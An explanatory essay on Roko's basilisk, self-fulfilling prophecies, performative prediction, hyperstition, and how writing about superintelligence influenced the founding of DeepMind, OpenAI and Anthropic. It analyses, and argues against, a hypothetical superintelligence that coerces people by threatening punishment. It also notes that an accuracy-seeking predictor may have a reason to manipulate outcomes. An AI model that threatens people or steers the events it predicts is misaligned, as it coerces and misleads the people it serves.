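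Suppose that helping machine A would cost you $100, and that you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A will exist and impose a loss you value at $1,000,000 if you don't help. Refusing has an expected loss of $1,000, so helping leaves you $900 better off in expectation. Now suppose there might also be a machine B, which would impose the same loss on anyone who had helped A. If B is as likely as A, the two expected losses cancel out and helping leaves you $100 worse off. If the chance of B is 0.8 in 1,000, helping leaves you $100 better off, but if it is 1.2 in 1,000, helping leaves you $300 worse off. The right choice therefore depends on a tiny difference between two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

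Imagining a worse punishment raises the stakes, but whether to help still depends on whether A or B is more likely. If both losses rise to $1 billion, helping is worth about $200,000 when A is slightly more likely than B, and costs about $200,000 when B is slightly more likely.

A similar problem arises in *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger claims to have magical powers and threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. One common answer is that handing over the wallet might just as easily cause the harm as prevent it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The name refers to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. One objection to the wager is that a different god might punish that belief. *Roko's Basilisk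 or Pascal's?* also connects Roko's thought experiment with older religious arguments.

The later LessWrong post denied that the possibilities cancel for the basilisk. It argued that the mugger could be threatening almost anything, whereas the basilisk would be a machine on this planet, built within a few decades by the people it threatens. This argument is partly right, because a machine that wants to exist has no motive to punish people for building it, so A itself is less likely to punish people for helping it. But this doesn't show that A is more likely than its rivals, or than a machine that punishes people for yielding to threats.

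One reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined rival machines competing for people's help. *Roko's Judge* would punish people who did not help and also reward those who did, so a sensible person would prefer it to the basilisk. *Roko's Discounter* would offer the same terms for a contribution as small as one cent. *Roko's Benefactor* would keep the reward and drop the punishment, and decent people would prefer it to all the others. Another reader replied that the winner would be *Roko's Deceiver*, which would promise anything without keeping its promises. That reply seems right as long as nobody can check the promises, and it applies to threats as well.

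The later post's author thought that superintelligences might be able to end this competition by cooperating, since logical decision theories exist largely to solve coordination problems. They might agree on a common demand, but they might equally agree on a rule against extortion, because any of them could meet something stronger than itself. The author worried that such a rule would not protect humans, much as humans leave animals out of their own agreements. A frightened person would then have to predict the outcome of a negotiation among many superintelligences, which is much harder than predicting what one would do.

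### Builders who saw it coming could build something else

In 2010, a commenter named Gerard told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, not donations. Roko, who wanted the design changed, replied that he was on the mob's side.

This objection is especially strong when people are trying to make the machine benevolent. Yudkowsky argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values, so a machine that used them would not be friendly in the sense he intended. Its builders would see this behaviour as a failure and try to prevent it.

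Builders who are careless or do not know what they are making might produce a punishing machine by accident, and it might take only one such group. But if they cannot foresee what the machine will do, its policy cannot influence them in advance. Builders who knew enough to be influenced by the threat would also know enough to see a reason not to build the machine.

That leaves people who foresee the punishing machine and help build it only because they are sure that somebody else will build it anyway. They would need to know another group's machine in detail and have no way to stop it, and that group would have to go ahead despite understanding the machine at least as well as these people do.

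### When would punishing pay?

The objections work together because each removes some of the circumstances in which a machine would have a reason to punish people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people know about Roko's argument. Each person who helps adds 10 units of whatever the machine values, and punishing each person who did not help uses up 1 unit.

| | Machine's total if it punishes | Machine's total if it does not |
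|---|---|---|
| **The machine reasons causally, and 30 people helped** | 230 | 300 |
| **The machine follows the best policy, and everyone refuses threats** | −100 | 0 |
| **The machine follows the best policy, and people would yield but cannot predict it, so 30 help on a guess** | 230 | 300 |
| **The machine follows the best policy, and people would yield and can predict it** | 1,000 | 0 |

The machine that reasons causally already has the 300 units it gained from its 30 helpers. It would lose 70 units by punishing the other 70 people, and the punishment would have no other effect.

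A machine that follows the best policy compares what people would have done under each policy. If all 100 people refuse to give in to threats, a policy of punishing gains no helpers and uses 100 units. If they would give in but cannot predict what the machine will do, the same 30 people make the same guess and help under either policy, so the machine saves 70 units by not punishing the other 70.

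Punishing benefits the machine only if people can predict it and would yield. If all 100 people meet both conditions, they will help a machine that punishes but not one that doesn't. The machine then has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing, although it never has to punish anyone, because everyone has helped. With these figures, the policy would still benefit the machine if only ten of the 100 could predict it and would yield, since their help would add 100 units and punishing the other 90 people would use 90. But those ten would need something like Alice's knowledge of Bob, and nobody has that knowledge of a superintelligence.

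In the case where people guess, the machine still gets its 30 helpers. They help because they are frightened, and they would be just as frightened if the machine were never going to punish anybody, so its actual policy has no effect on whether they help. If someone gives money to an AI company out of fear of the basilisk, the company can spend it, however bad the reasoning was. A false belief in Roko's argument could therefore help bring a superintelligence into existence, and refuting the argument does not show that nobody will act on it.

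### Agreement without a proof

The later LessWrong post complained that forum members agree the basilisk will not work but disagree about why. No single objection convinces everybody, which the post took as a sign that the question is still open.

It is a fair description of the discussion, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Roko's argument fails unless there is a machine with the right decision theory, people who can predict it, people who would yield, no rivals that spoil the incentive, and builders who go ahead anyway. Two people can therefore both reasonably reject the argument even if one is confident only that nobody can predict a superintelligence and the other is confident only that the decision theory is wrong. The author's remaining defence was that even a 0.1 per cent chance is too much when the punishment is terrible enough, but other machines could make opposite demands.

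Yudkowsky has said that he knows of further obstacles and is withholding them in case his public reasoning has a flaw. Nobody else can examine these objections, so they should not count for much either way.

The sceptics lack a general proof. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium", in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, but that nobody could yet prove this formally. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, the problem is still unsolved, and nobody has even formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. Nobody has shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, either. According to the entry, giving in would be a reason to think that a theory was not the best one.

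Part of the difficulty is distinguishing a threat from a hard bargain. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game starts from his opinion that $5 is fair. If the other player sincerely thinks that $6 is fair and follows the same rule, both will sometimes get nothing.

One commenter on the later post suggested studying computer programs instead of people. A researcher would write a program for an agent that reasons its way into believing that a distant machine is blackmailing it, with every step explicit, and then check whether each step is valid.

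## When can a prediction make itself come true?

Fear of the basilisk might lead people to build a superintelligence, and so might the much more common belief that somebody will build one soon. If a prediction is only about what people will do, it can come true just because enough people believe it. The prediction that a superintelligence will exist also depends on whether anyone can make one work.

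### A bank run needs only believers

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the idea with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out much of its depositors' money, so it cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails.

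Merton started from a remark by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are false at the start. He thought beliefs could make themselves true only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentioned self-defeating predictions, which he called "suicidal prophecy".

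Afterwards, the facts seem to prove the depositors right. Merton called this a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the outcome as evidence that he was right from the beginning. To get round this problem, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) proposes asking whether the outcome would change if only the belief were different. Millingville's bank would have survived if its depositors had believed it was sound, so the rumour was self-fulfilling. If the bank had already lost its money, it would have failed whatever they believed, and the rumour would simply have been accurate. Depositors in the queue cannot tell which is happening.

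The same problem will arise if somebody builds a superintelligence. Everyone who predicted it will have been right, but that will not show that their predictions helped bring it about.

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this, so he doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By that standard, engineers who know that a superintelligence will exist only if people like them build it are not caught in one either. An executive might be, if he says that superintelligence is inevitable while his own company spends billions building it.

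### A machine also has to work

In a bank run, the bank fails simply because enough depositors ask for their money. Merton's other examples are similar. Two governments that each believe war is inevitable treat each other's defensive measures as threats, and pile up weapons until they fight. A student who is sure of failing an exam fails because they spend more time worrying than studying.

Prices also depend on what people do. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts the standard example, Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's study of the Black-Scholes-Merton model. The model is a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. MacKenzie and Millo argued that the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. An option's market price is whatever traders will pay for it, so if enough of them trust a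 formula, the market price will match the one it gives.

A superintelligence is different because deciding to build one is not enough to create it. People who believe in the prediction can contribute money, staff and decades of effort, but their confidence doesn't affect whether the method works. MacKenzie later distinguished between models that change what people do and models that make the world more like what they describe. A prediction of superintelligence could easily change what people do without helping to bring one about.

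Belief in high returns can make itself true for a while even when no real business produces them, as Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston after the First World War shows. Ponzi said he could buy international reply coupons, which people exchanged for postage, cheaply in Italy and turn them into dollars in the United States. He promised investors a 40 per cent return in 90 days, and soon 50 per cent in 45 days. He never tried to trade the coupons. Later investors' money paid the earlier investors, whose profits then attracted more people, but such schemes always run out of new investors. AI companies differ from Ponzi because they sell products that work. Still, heavy investment in them is evidence of what investors believe, and it takes other evidence to show that a method will lead to superintelligence.

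The belief that a rival country is racing to build superintelligence can make itself true, because a race consists of what governments and companies do. If two governments wrongly suspect each other of running a crash programme, each may start one in response. Their suspicions don't affect whether the programmes can succeed.

### A forecast that stays right after people read it

Some economists asked whether a published forecast could ever be right if people react to it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. But two papers in 1954 showed that, under certain conditions, at least one forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls, while Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was mainly about market prices.

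Suppose 60 per cent of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to support the underdog, so she loses one point for every four points that a published forecast is above 50 per cent. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, the candidate will get only 57.5 per cent, and the forecast will be wrong. But a forecast of 58 per cent will be right, because it is eight points above 50, so the candidate will lose two of her 60 points and get 58.

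Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the general problem as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast, *p* is the outcome, and *R* is the rule that gives the outcome once people have reacted to the forecast. A correct forecast is a *fixed point* of *R*, a value that the rule leaves unchanged, such as 58 in the example.

A fixed point must exist if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. A vote share is bounded because it lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A square graph shows why these conditions are enough, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of outcomes cannot start below the diagonal, because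 no outcome is less than 0, and it cannot finish above it, because no outcome is more than 100. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this result to many variables at once.

There may be no correct forecast if people's response to the forecast is not continuous. Suppose everybody in town visits a bar if the forecast attendance is below 60 per cent, and nobody visits if it is 60 per cent or more. Every forecast will then be wrong. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a correct forecast may also fail to exist in a model of a whole economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

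The 1954 results do not mean that forecasters can bring about whatever outcome they choose by announcing it. In the election example, if a pollster published a forecast of 90 per cent, the candidate would get 50. The fixed point may also be trivial. Suppose the forecast is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence this century, and that no method could work. The chance is then zero whatever anyone publishes. The curve runs flat along the bottom of the square and touches the diagonal only at zero, so the theorem holds, and the only correct forecast is zero.

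There can also be more than one fixed point. Millingville's bank survives if everyone believes a forecast that nobody will panic, and it fails if everyone believes a forecast of panic. Palacio-Vera explains how cases like this differ from ones like the election by dividing people into *trackers*, who do what they expect most others to do, and *hermits*, who do the opposite. Worried depositors are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. When nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though nobody could have made a correct private one. When there are many hermits, the main difficulty is making a correct private forecast. An investor who buys into AI because other investors will is a tracker, while one who stays away because the field is crowded is a hermit.

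Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know all of *R*, including how much people will believe the forecast.

### The same problem in machine learning

Software now makes many of the predictions that people act on. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed mathematically how a machine-learning model's predictions can change the outcomes they predict. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They call a model *performatively stable* if it makes the best predictions under the conditions that its own predictions help create. A developer can arrive at a stable model by repeatedly retraining on new data, provided that the measure of error meets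 certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model don't change the world too much. Otherwise, the model may keep changing indefinitely.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point of forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. A forecaster who publishes 60 finds that the chance of heads is now 62 per cent. If she publishes 62, it rises to 62.4, and if she keeps updating, she settles at 62.5, where the forecast matches the chance of heads. If μ is the coin's bias towards heads when the forecast is 50 per cent (10 points here) and ε is the strength of the feedback (0.2), the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) points above 50 per cent.

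The forecaster would minimise her squared error, the usual measure, by publishing about 66.7 per cent instead of the stable forecast, even though the coin would then land heads only 63.3 per cent of the time. Her exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided, and so easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can therefore have a reason to influence events.

The 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that works even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in people's behaviour, because the forecaster can choose at random among several forecasts. In the bar example, she could forecast just under 60 per cent on six nights out of ten and 60 per cent on the other four. The bar would be full on six nights and empty on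 four, so the average forecast and average attendance would both be about 60 per cent. But anyone planning an evening would learn almost nothing from a forecast of about 60 per cent every night. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of whether they match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

### How much effort could talk add?

The coin's arithmetic also works for talk that attracts people and money to a project. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

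Effort next year = *a* + *k* × effort this year

Effort here means the work and money that go into building a superintelligence. Each year, profit and curiosity would bring in an amount *a* anyway. People also talk about the present effort in news stories, sales pitches and warnings, and for each unit of effort this year, that talk attracts *k* units next year. If *k* is between −1 and 1, effort settles at *a*/(1 − *k*), which has the same form as the stable forecast for the coin. Each case in the table starts with an effort of 100.

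| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 100, *k* = 0.2** | 120 | 124 | 125 | 125 |
| ***a* = 100, *k* = 0.8** | 180 | 244 | 457 | 500 |
| ***a* = 100, *k* = −0.2** | 80 | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| ***a* = 0, *k* = 0.8** | 80 | 64 | 11 | 0 |

If *a* is 100 and talk has no effect, effort is 100. Talk adds 25 units of effort when *k* is 0.2 and 400 units when *k* is 0.8. When *k* is −0.2, talk reduces effort by about 17 units, perhaps because warnings put off more people than sales pitches attract. Trackers tend to raise *k*, and hermits lower it.

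In the last row, nobody would work on superintelligence for profit or out of curiosity, so all the effort comes from talk. Each unit of effort inspires only 0.8 of a unit the next year, so the project dies away. Talk alone could sustain the project only if *k* were at least 1. That might happen for a few years in a boom but could not last, because the world would run out of investors and engineers.

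A single burst of talk can still matter after its effect on yearly effort has faded. Suppose a bestselling book about superintelligence adds 10 units of effort in one year, and *k* is 0.8. That effort leads to 8 more units the next year, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50. Yearly effort eventually returns to what it would have been without the book, but people have done 50 extra units of work, so they might build the machine sooner.

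This effort can produce a superintelligence only if the method works. Suppose that, with a workable method, 125 units of effort a year would give a 40 per cent chance of success this century and 500 units would give 80 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a workable method exists, raising *k* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the overall chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that one exists, the same increase raises the overall chance from 2 to 4 per cent. More effort could also help people discover new methods, but only if such methods exist.

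Real effort doesn't follow such a simple rule, and *a* and *k* would change from year to year. The origins of today's AI companies are evidence about the past values of *a* and *k*, and current spending and legislation are evidence about the present values.

Building a superintelligence would also take physical equipment. People can persuade each other to buy computer chips, but they can't do the chips' work by thinking and talking. Estimates put the training of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If all 8 billion people on Earth each did one calculation a second, nonstop, they would need about 2 billion years to do that many. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would require much more computing than this or much less.

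### Hyperstition at its strongest

Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) made a much bolder claim for the power of ideas. The Ccru was a group of philosophers, writers and musicians that Sadie Plant set up at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and Land led it after she left academia. O’Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, reproduces the definition of hyperstition from the group's website, which has four parts. A hyperstition is:

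1. a part of culture that "makes itself real"
2. a fiction that works as a time machine
3. something that makes coincidences more intense
4. a summons to the "Old Ones"

O'Sullivan reads the first two parts together as describing a vision of the future that causes the history leading up to it. He treats coincidence as a side effect. The Old Ones are the ancient monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, part of a mythology in which something nonhuman causes events.

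Land also defined hyperstition more plainly, as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component" (quoted in Avanessian and Hennig's *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*). He added that capitalist economies are extremely sensitive to it, because confidence strengthens them and a lack of it weakens them.

Land's favourite example was cyberspace. The novelist William Gibson introduced the word in a 1982 short story and made it famous in *Neuromancer* two years later, when very few people had used a computer network. Land argued that the fiction helped attract the investment that made cyberspace real.

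His largest claim, made in the 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", was that the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself out of its enemy's resources. According to O'Sullivan, "Meltdown", another of his essays from the 1990s, presents humans as little more than puppets of this process.

A prediction of superintelligence could help make itself come true through investors, who value a company by what they expect it to earn. If they expect thinking machines to be enormously profitable, companies that might build them can raise money years before they make a profit. The companies spend the money on chips and researchers, and their machines get better. The improvement makes the original expectation more believable, so investors put in more. A company that doubts the prediction may have to join in anyway, for fear of losing customers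 to its rivals. This process could produce superintelligence even if nobody ever decided that it should exist.

On this reading, Land's claim is that *k* is close to 1 for artificial intelligence, or even above 1 for a while. This is more plausible than the idea that stories create machines. Unlike a rumour about a bank, which spreads whether or not the bank is sound, this loop depends on products that people can test, and each product that works could attract more effort than talk alone would.

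Others have used the idea of a feedback loop without the mythology. Alex Williams, a left-wing theorist, wanted to use hyperstition to create visions of a future after capitalism. *Nick Land November*, a column in Spike Art Magazine, suggests that Land's scenario has in some sense already come true, citing AI companies' investments in one another. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia puts money into OpenAI, whose models run on Nvidia's chips. But the columnist rejects Land's belief that the outcome is settled, and argues that people have created this path, partly through weak policy and regulation.

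### What Land's critics reply

The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who once wrote for the Hyperstition website, attacked Land in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published on the website Triple Ampersand in December 2025. He accuses Land of turning a prediction into a justification, so that whatever wins is right because it won. He argues that this lets Land dismiss any objection as a symptom of human panic instead of answering it.

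Negarestani also disputes the idea that competition selects winners as impartially as a law of nature. What survives depends on the environment, and people make the environment in which companies compete and can change its rules. For example, a law that made AI companies pay for any harm they caused might lower both *a* and *k*.

This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that expectations attract investment, which then strengthens the expectations, because people may fail to stop such a loop even if they can.

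Another problem with the Ccru's definition is that it covers only ideas that make themselves real, so a fiction that fails doesn't qualify as a hyperstition and can't count against the theory. Cyberspace is weak evidence for the theory because Land chose the example after it had succeeded. The American network ARPANET had been linking computers since 1969, so people might well have built the internet on much the same schedule without Gibson's fiction. A fair test would start with predictions that attracted belief and money, then count how many came true.

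Many predictions attracted belief or money and still did not come true. In 1968, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed a Pan Am spaceplane carrying a passenger into orbit, and the real airline began taking names for flights to the Moon. More than 90,000 people joined the waiting list, but Pan Am collapsed in 1991 without having flown anyone there. Between 1946 and 1961, the United States spent about $1 billion developing a nuclear-powered aircraft, but none ever flew under nuclear power. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Researchers are still working on it, and no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Alchemists had centuries of belief and royal money behind them, but no chemical process can turn lead into gold.

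Land could answer that he never claimed every fiction would come true. But then something besides the fiction must determine which ones do, and in these cases it was mostly cost, engineering and physics. He could also point out that AI, unlike alchemy, has already produced machines that write software and prove theorems. This success is a reason to think that *k* could be high for AI, since it gives people more to talk about. It is equally a reason to think that *a* is high, because a working product will attract customers and investors even if nobody has written a story about it.

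## Did writing about superintelligence help start the companies now pursuing it?

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, one of the company's fiercest critics, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can do. Companies that hope to build a superintelligence usually expect to reach AGI first. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind raise money when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

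Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, presented it as Altman's retort to a man who blamed him and his peers for humanity's likely destruction. Altman had an obvious reason to enjoy the irony, and "more than anyone else" is an opinion nobody can check. The rest of the post describes particular events that other people have also described.

### A lecture, a summit and two million dollars

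When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. He later decided that it would probably be fatal. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey (2025) credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and strongly influencing the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

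The DeepMind founder closest to Yudkowsky's circle was Shane Legg, who finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. But Legg traces his beliefs to a different author, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed them around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this would make it increasingly worthwhile to find learning methods that could use both, and that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train a machine on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

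Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, was also inspired by a book. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Hassabis had wanted to build a powerful AI since he was about 17. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* convinced him in his late teens that it was possible. Hassabis also identifies with the boy hero of the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*, who saves humanity from aliens, but he read it at around 30, and Mallaby concludes that he "would've done AI anyway" without it.

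Both founders therefore owed something to writing about thinking machines, though little of that writing was Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil and Hofstadter would still have been there without him. If nobody had ever written about intelligent machines, the world would have been much less like ours, and it is hard to say whether either man would have gone into the field.

Mallaby traces DeepMind to a lecture that Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and warned that people might be unable to control it. When someone in the audience pointed out that he had offered no remedy, Legg giggled and asked how anyone could stop it. Mallaby told the magazine Persuasion that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. They held research posts at the same neuroscience unit of University College London, so they would probably have met anyway, but they might have taken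 longer to discover that they shared an ambition.

They then needed money. *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligence. Yudkowsky had helped start the conference, and Thiel was one of its backers. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey also writes that Yudkowsky connected DeepMind with Thiel, and this account is consistent with what Altman wrote about DeepMind's funding.

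The introduction got the founders a hearing, but Hassabis still had to persuade the investors. Mallaby gives most of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, who was captivated by Hassabis in person. The other partners disliked the idea of a company in London, and Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings. According to Mallaby, the firm paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Thiel saw Hassabis as a missionary who would only ever start one company, and who would happily have done the same work at a university if one could have supported it.

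This link is the best documented, but not all the accounts are independent. Mallaby interviewed about 100 insiders and spent two hours at a time with Hassabis, and the reviews of his book repeat what he learned. The people involved aren't neutral either. A founder may prefer to be seen as a lifelong visionary than as someone who happened to meet a wealthy backer, and an investor benefits from having spotted him.

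### Musk was worried before Bostrom's book appeared

Elon Musk also put money into DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, says that Musk bragged about the investment to Google co-founder Larry Page, and that this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

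Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a machine could easily end up pursuing goals disastrous for people, came out that July. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book may have strengthened his worry, but it cannot have started it, because he had tried to buy DeepMind months before the book was published. Even so, people often cite his recommendation as the moment when the book set off the founding of OpenAI.

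Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, left a clearer record. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed Yudkowsky's institute. In May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI that December.

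The email became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence than Altman's 2023 post, because Altman wrote it before the company existed and was not trying to tease a critic. It shows that he had read the warnings and taken them seriously, and then decided to build the machine. His worry became a reason to build it because he believed somebody would do so whatever he did. If he had thought a ban could work, the same worry would have been a reason to campaign for one.

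Mallaby told Persuasion that the first conversations between Musk and Altman were entirely about safety, and in particular about being safer than DeepMind. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes a less flattering passage from Mallaby's book, in which DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They heard DeepMind's plans and then backed a rival, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. Musk was still bitter that Hassabis had turned down his bid, and had quarrelled with Page at a party, where Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

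Fear of superintelligence, dislike of Google and wounded pride were all reasons to found OpenAI, and it is not possible to say how much each contributed. Hagey adds that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had pushed Altman towards ambitious engineering, including AI, and that the two discussed DeepMind's progress. Musk and OpenAI have since fought in court over what the founders intended, so both sides have a reason to remember 2015 selectively.

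Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision is plausible if it means that Yudkowsky's ideas reached the founders, partly through Bostrom, and Altman knows his own thinking best. But Yudkowsky did not want this result, and he has blamed Musk for destroying a spirit of cooperation among the few people then working towards AGI.

### Anthropic's founders were already building large models

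Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has said the group believed that language models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that more computing power would not be enough to make them safe. Legg told Patel that he had known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and that they had discussed AGI safety on and off ever since.

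Some of the money also came from people who had read about superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, took up the subject after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He invested early in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He is perhaps the simplest example in this history of someone whose reading about superintelligence led him to fund companies pursuing it.

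Worry about safety explains the founding of Anthropic better than the founding of either of the other companies. But it explains why the founders set up a separate company, and much less about why anyone was building large language models. Amodei and several of his colleagues had led that work at OpenAI, and they would probably have stayed and continued it if they had been less worried.

Their departure may still have affected the pace. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, which Anthropic had built but was holding back. If the story is right, a company founded for the sake of caution helped to speed up the release of ChatGPT.

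### What the writing did not supply

None of these founders could have done much without four or five things that came from elsewhere.

| | Who produced it | What they wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| **Graphics processors** | Nvidia and other chipmakers | Video games, and later scientific computing |
| **ImageNet (2009)** | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues | Research on recognising objects in pictures |
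| **AlexNet (2012)** | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton | An entry in the ImageNet contest |
| **The transformer (2017)** | Eight researchers, mostly at Google | Machine translation |
| **Text on the web** | Hundreds of millions of people | Everything that people write about |

Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once, which video games need to draw a scene. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical connections, needs similar arithmetic. Gamers paid for decades of improvement in these chips before AI researchers became important customers.

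ImageNet is a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs had to name the objects in photographs they had never seen, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. Krizhevsky had trained the network in less than a week on two graphics processors made for gamers.

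Because of that result, many researchers switched to neural networks and companies began to fund them. Legg told Patel that ImageNet was very influential in attracting investment to the field, and that DeepMind had nothing to do with it. Within months of the contest, Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding against one another to hire Hinton and his two students.

The transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Earlier networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors and train on far more text. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

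Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, read the transformer paper the day it appeared. Mallaby told Ferriss that Sutskever ran down the corridor and told his colleague Alec Radford to drop everything and build a language model with the new architecture. He recognised the paper's importance quickly because he had been thinking about how to model sequences since his doctorate. His technical preparation was what mattered here, because a reader who knew only Bostrom's book would not have known what to do with a transformer.

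Some of these researchers would have kept going out of curiosity, whatever anyone wrote about the dangers. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes an exchange in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

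These inventions make Altman's "more than anyone else" claim very hard to defend, but they don't show that the writing contributed nothing. The chips and papers were available to everyone, but somebody still had to decide to spend a fortune combining them.

### Would similar laboratories have formed anyway?

Large companies were already building AI laboratories for commercial reasons. Google started its Brain team in 2011, and Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013. Both wanted better search results, advertisements, photo tagging and speech recognition. These teams would have existed even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about superintelligence, and Google Brain helped invent the transformer.

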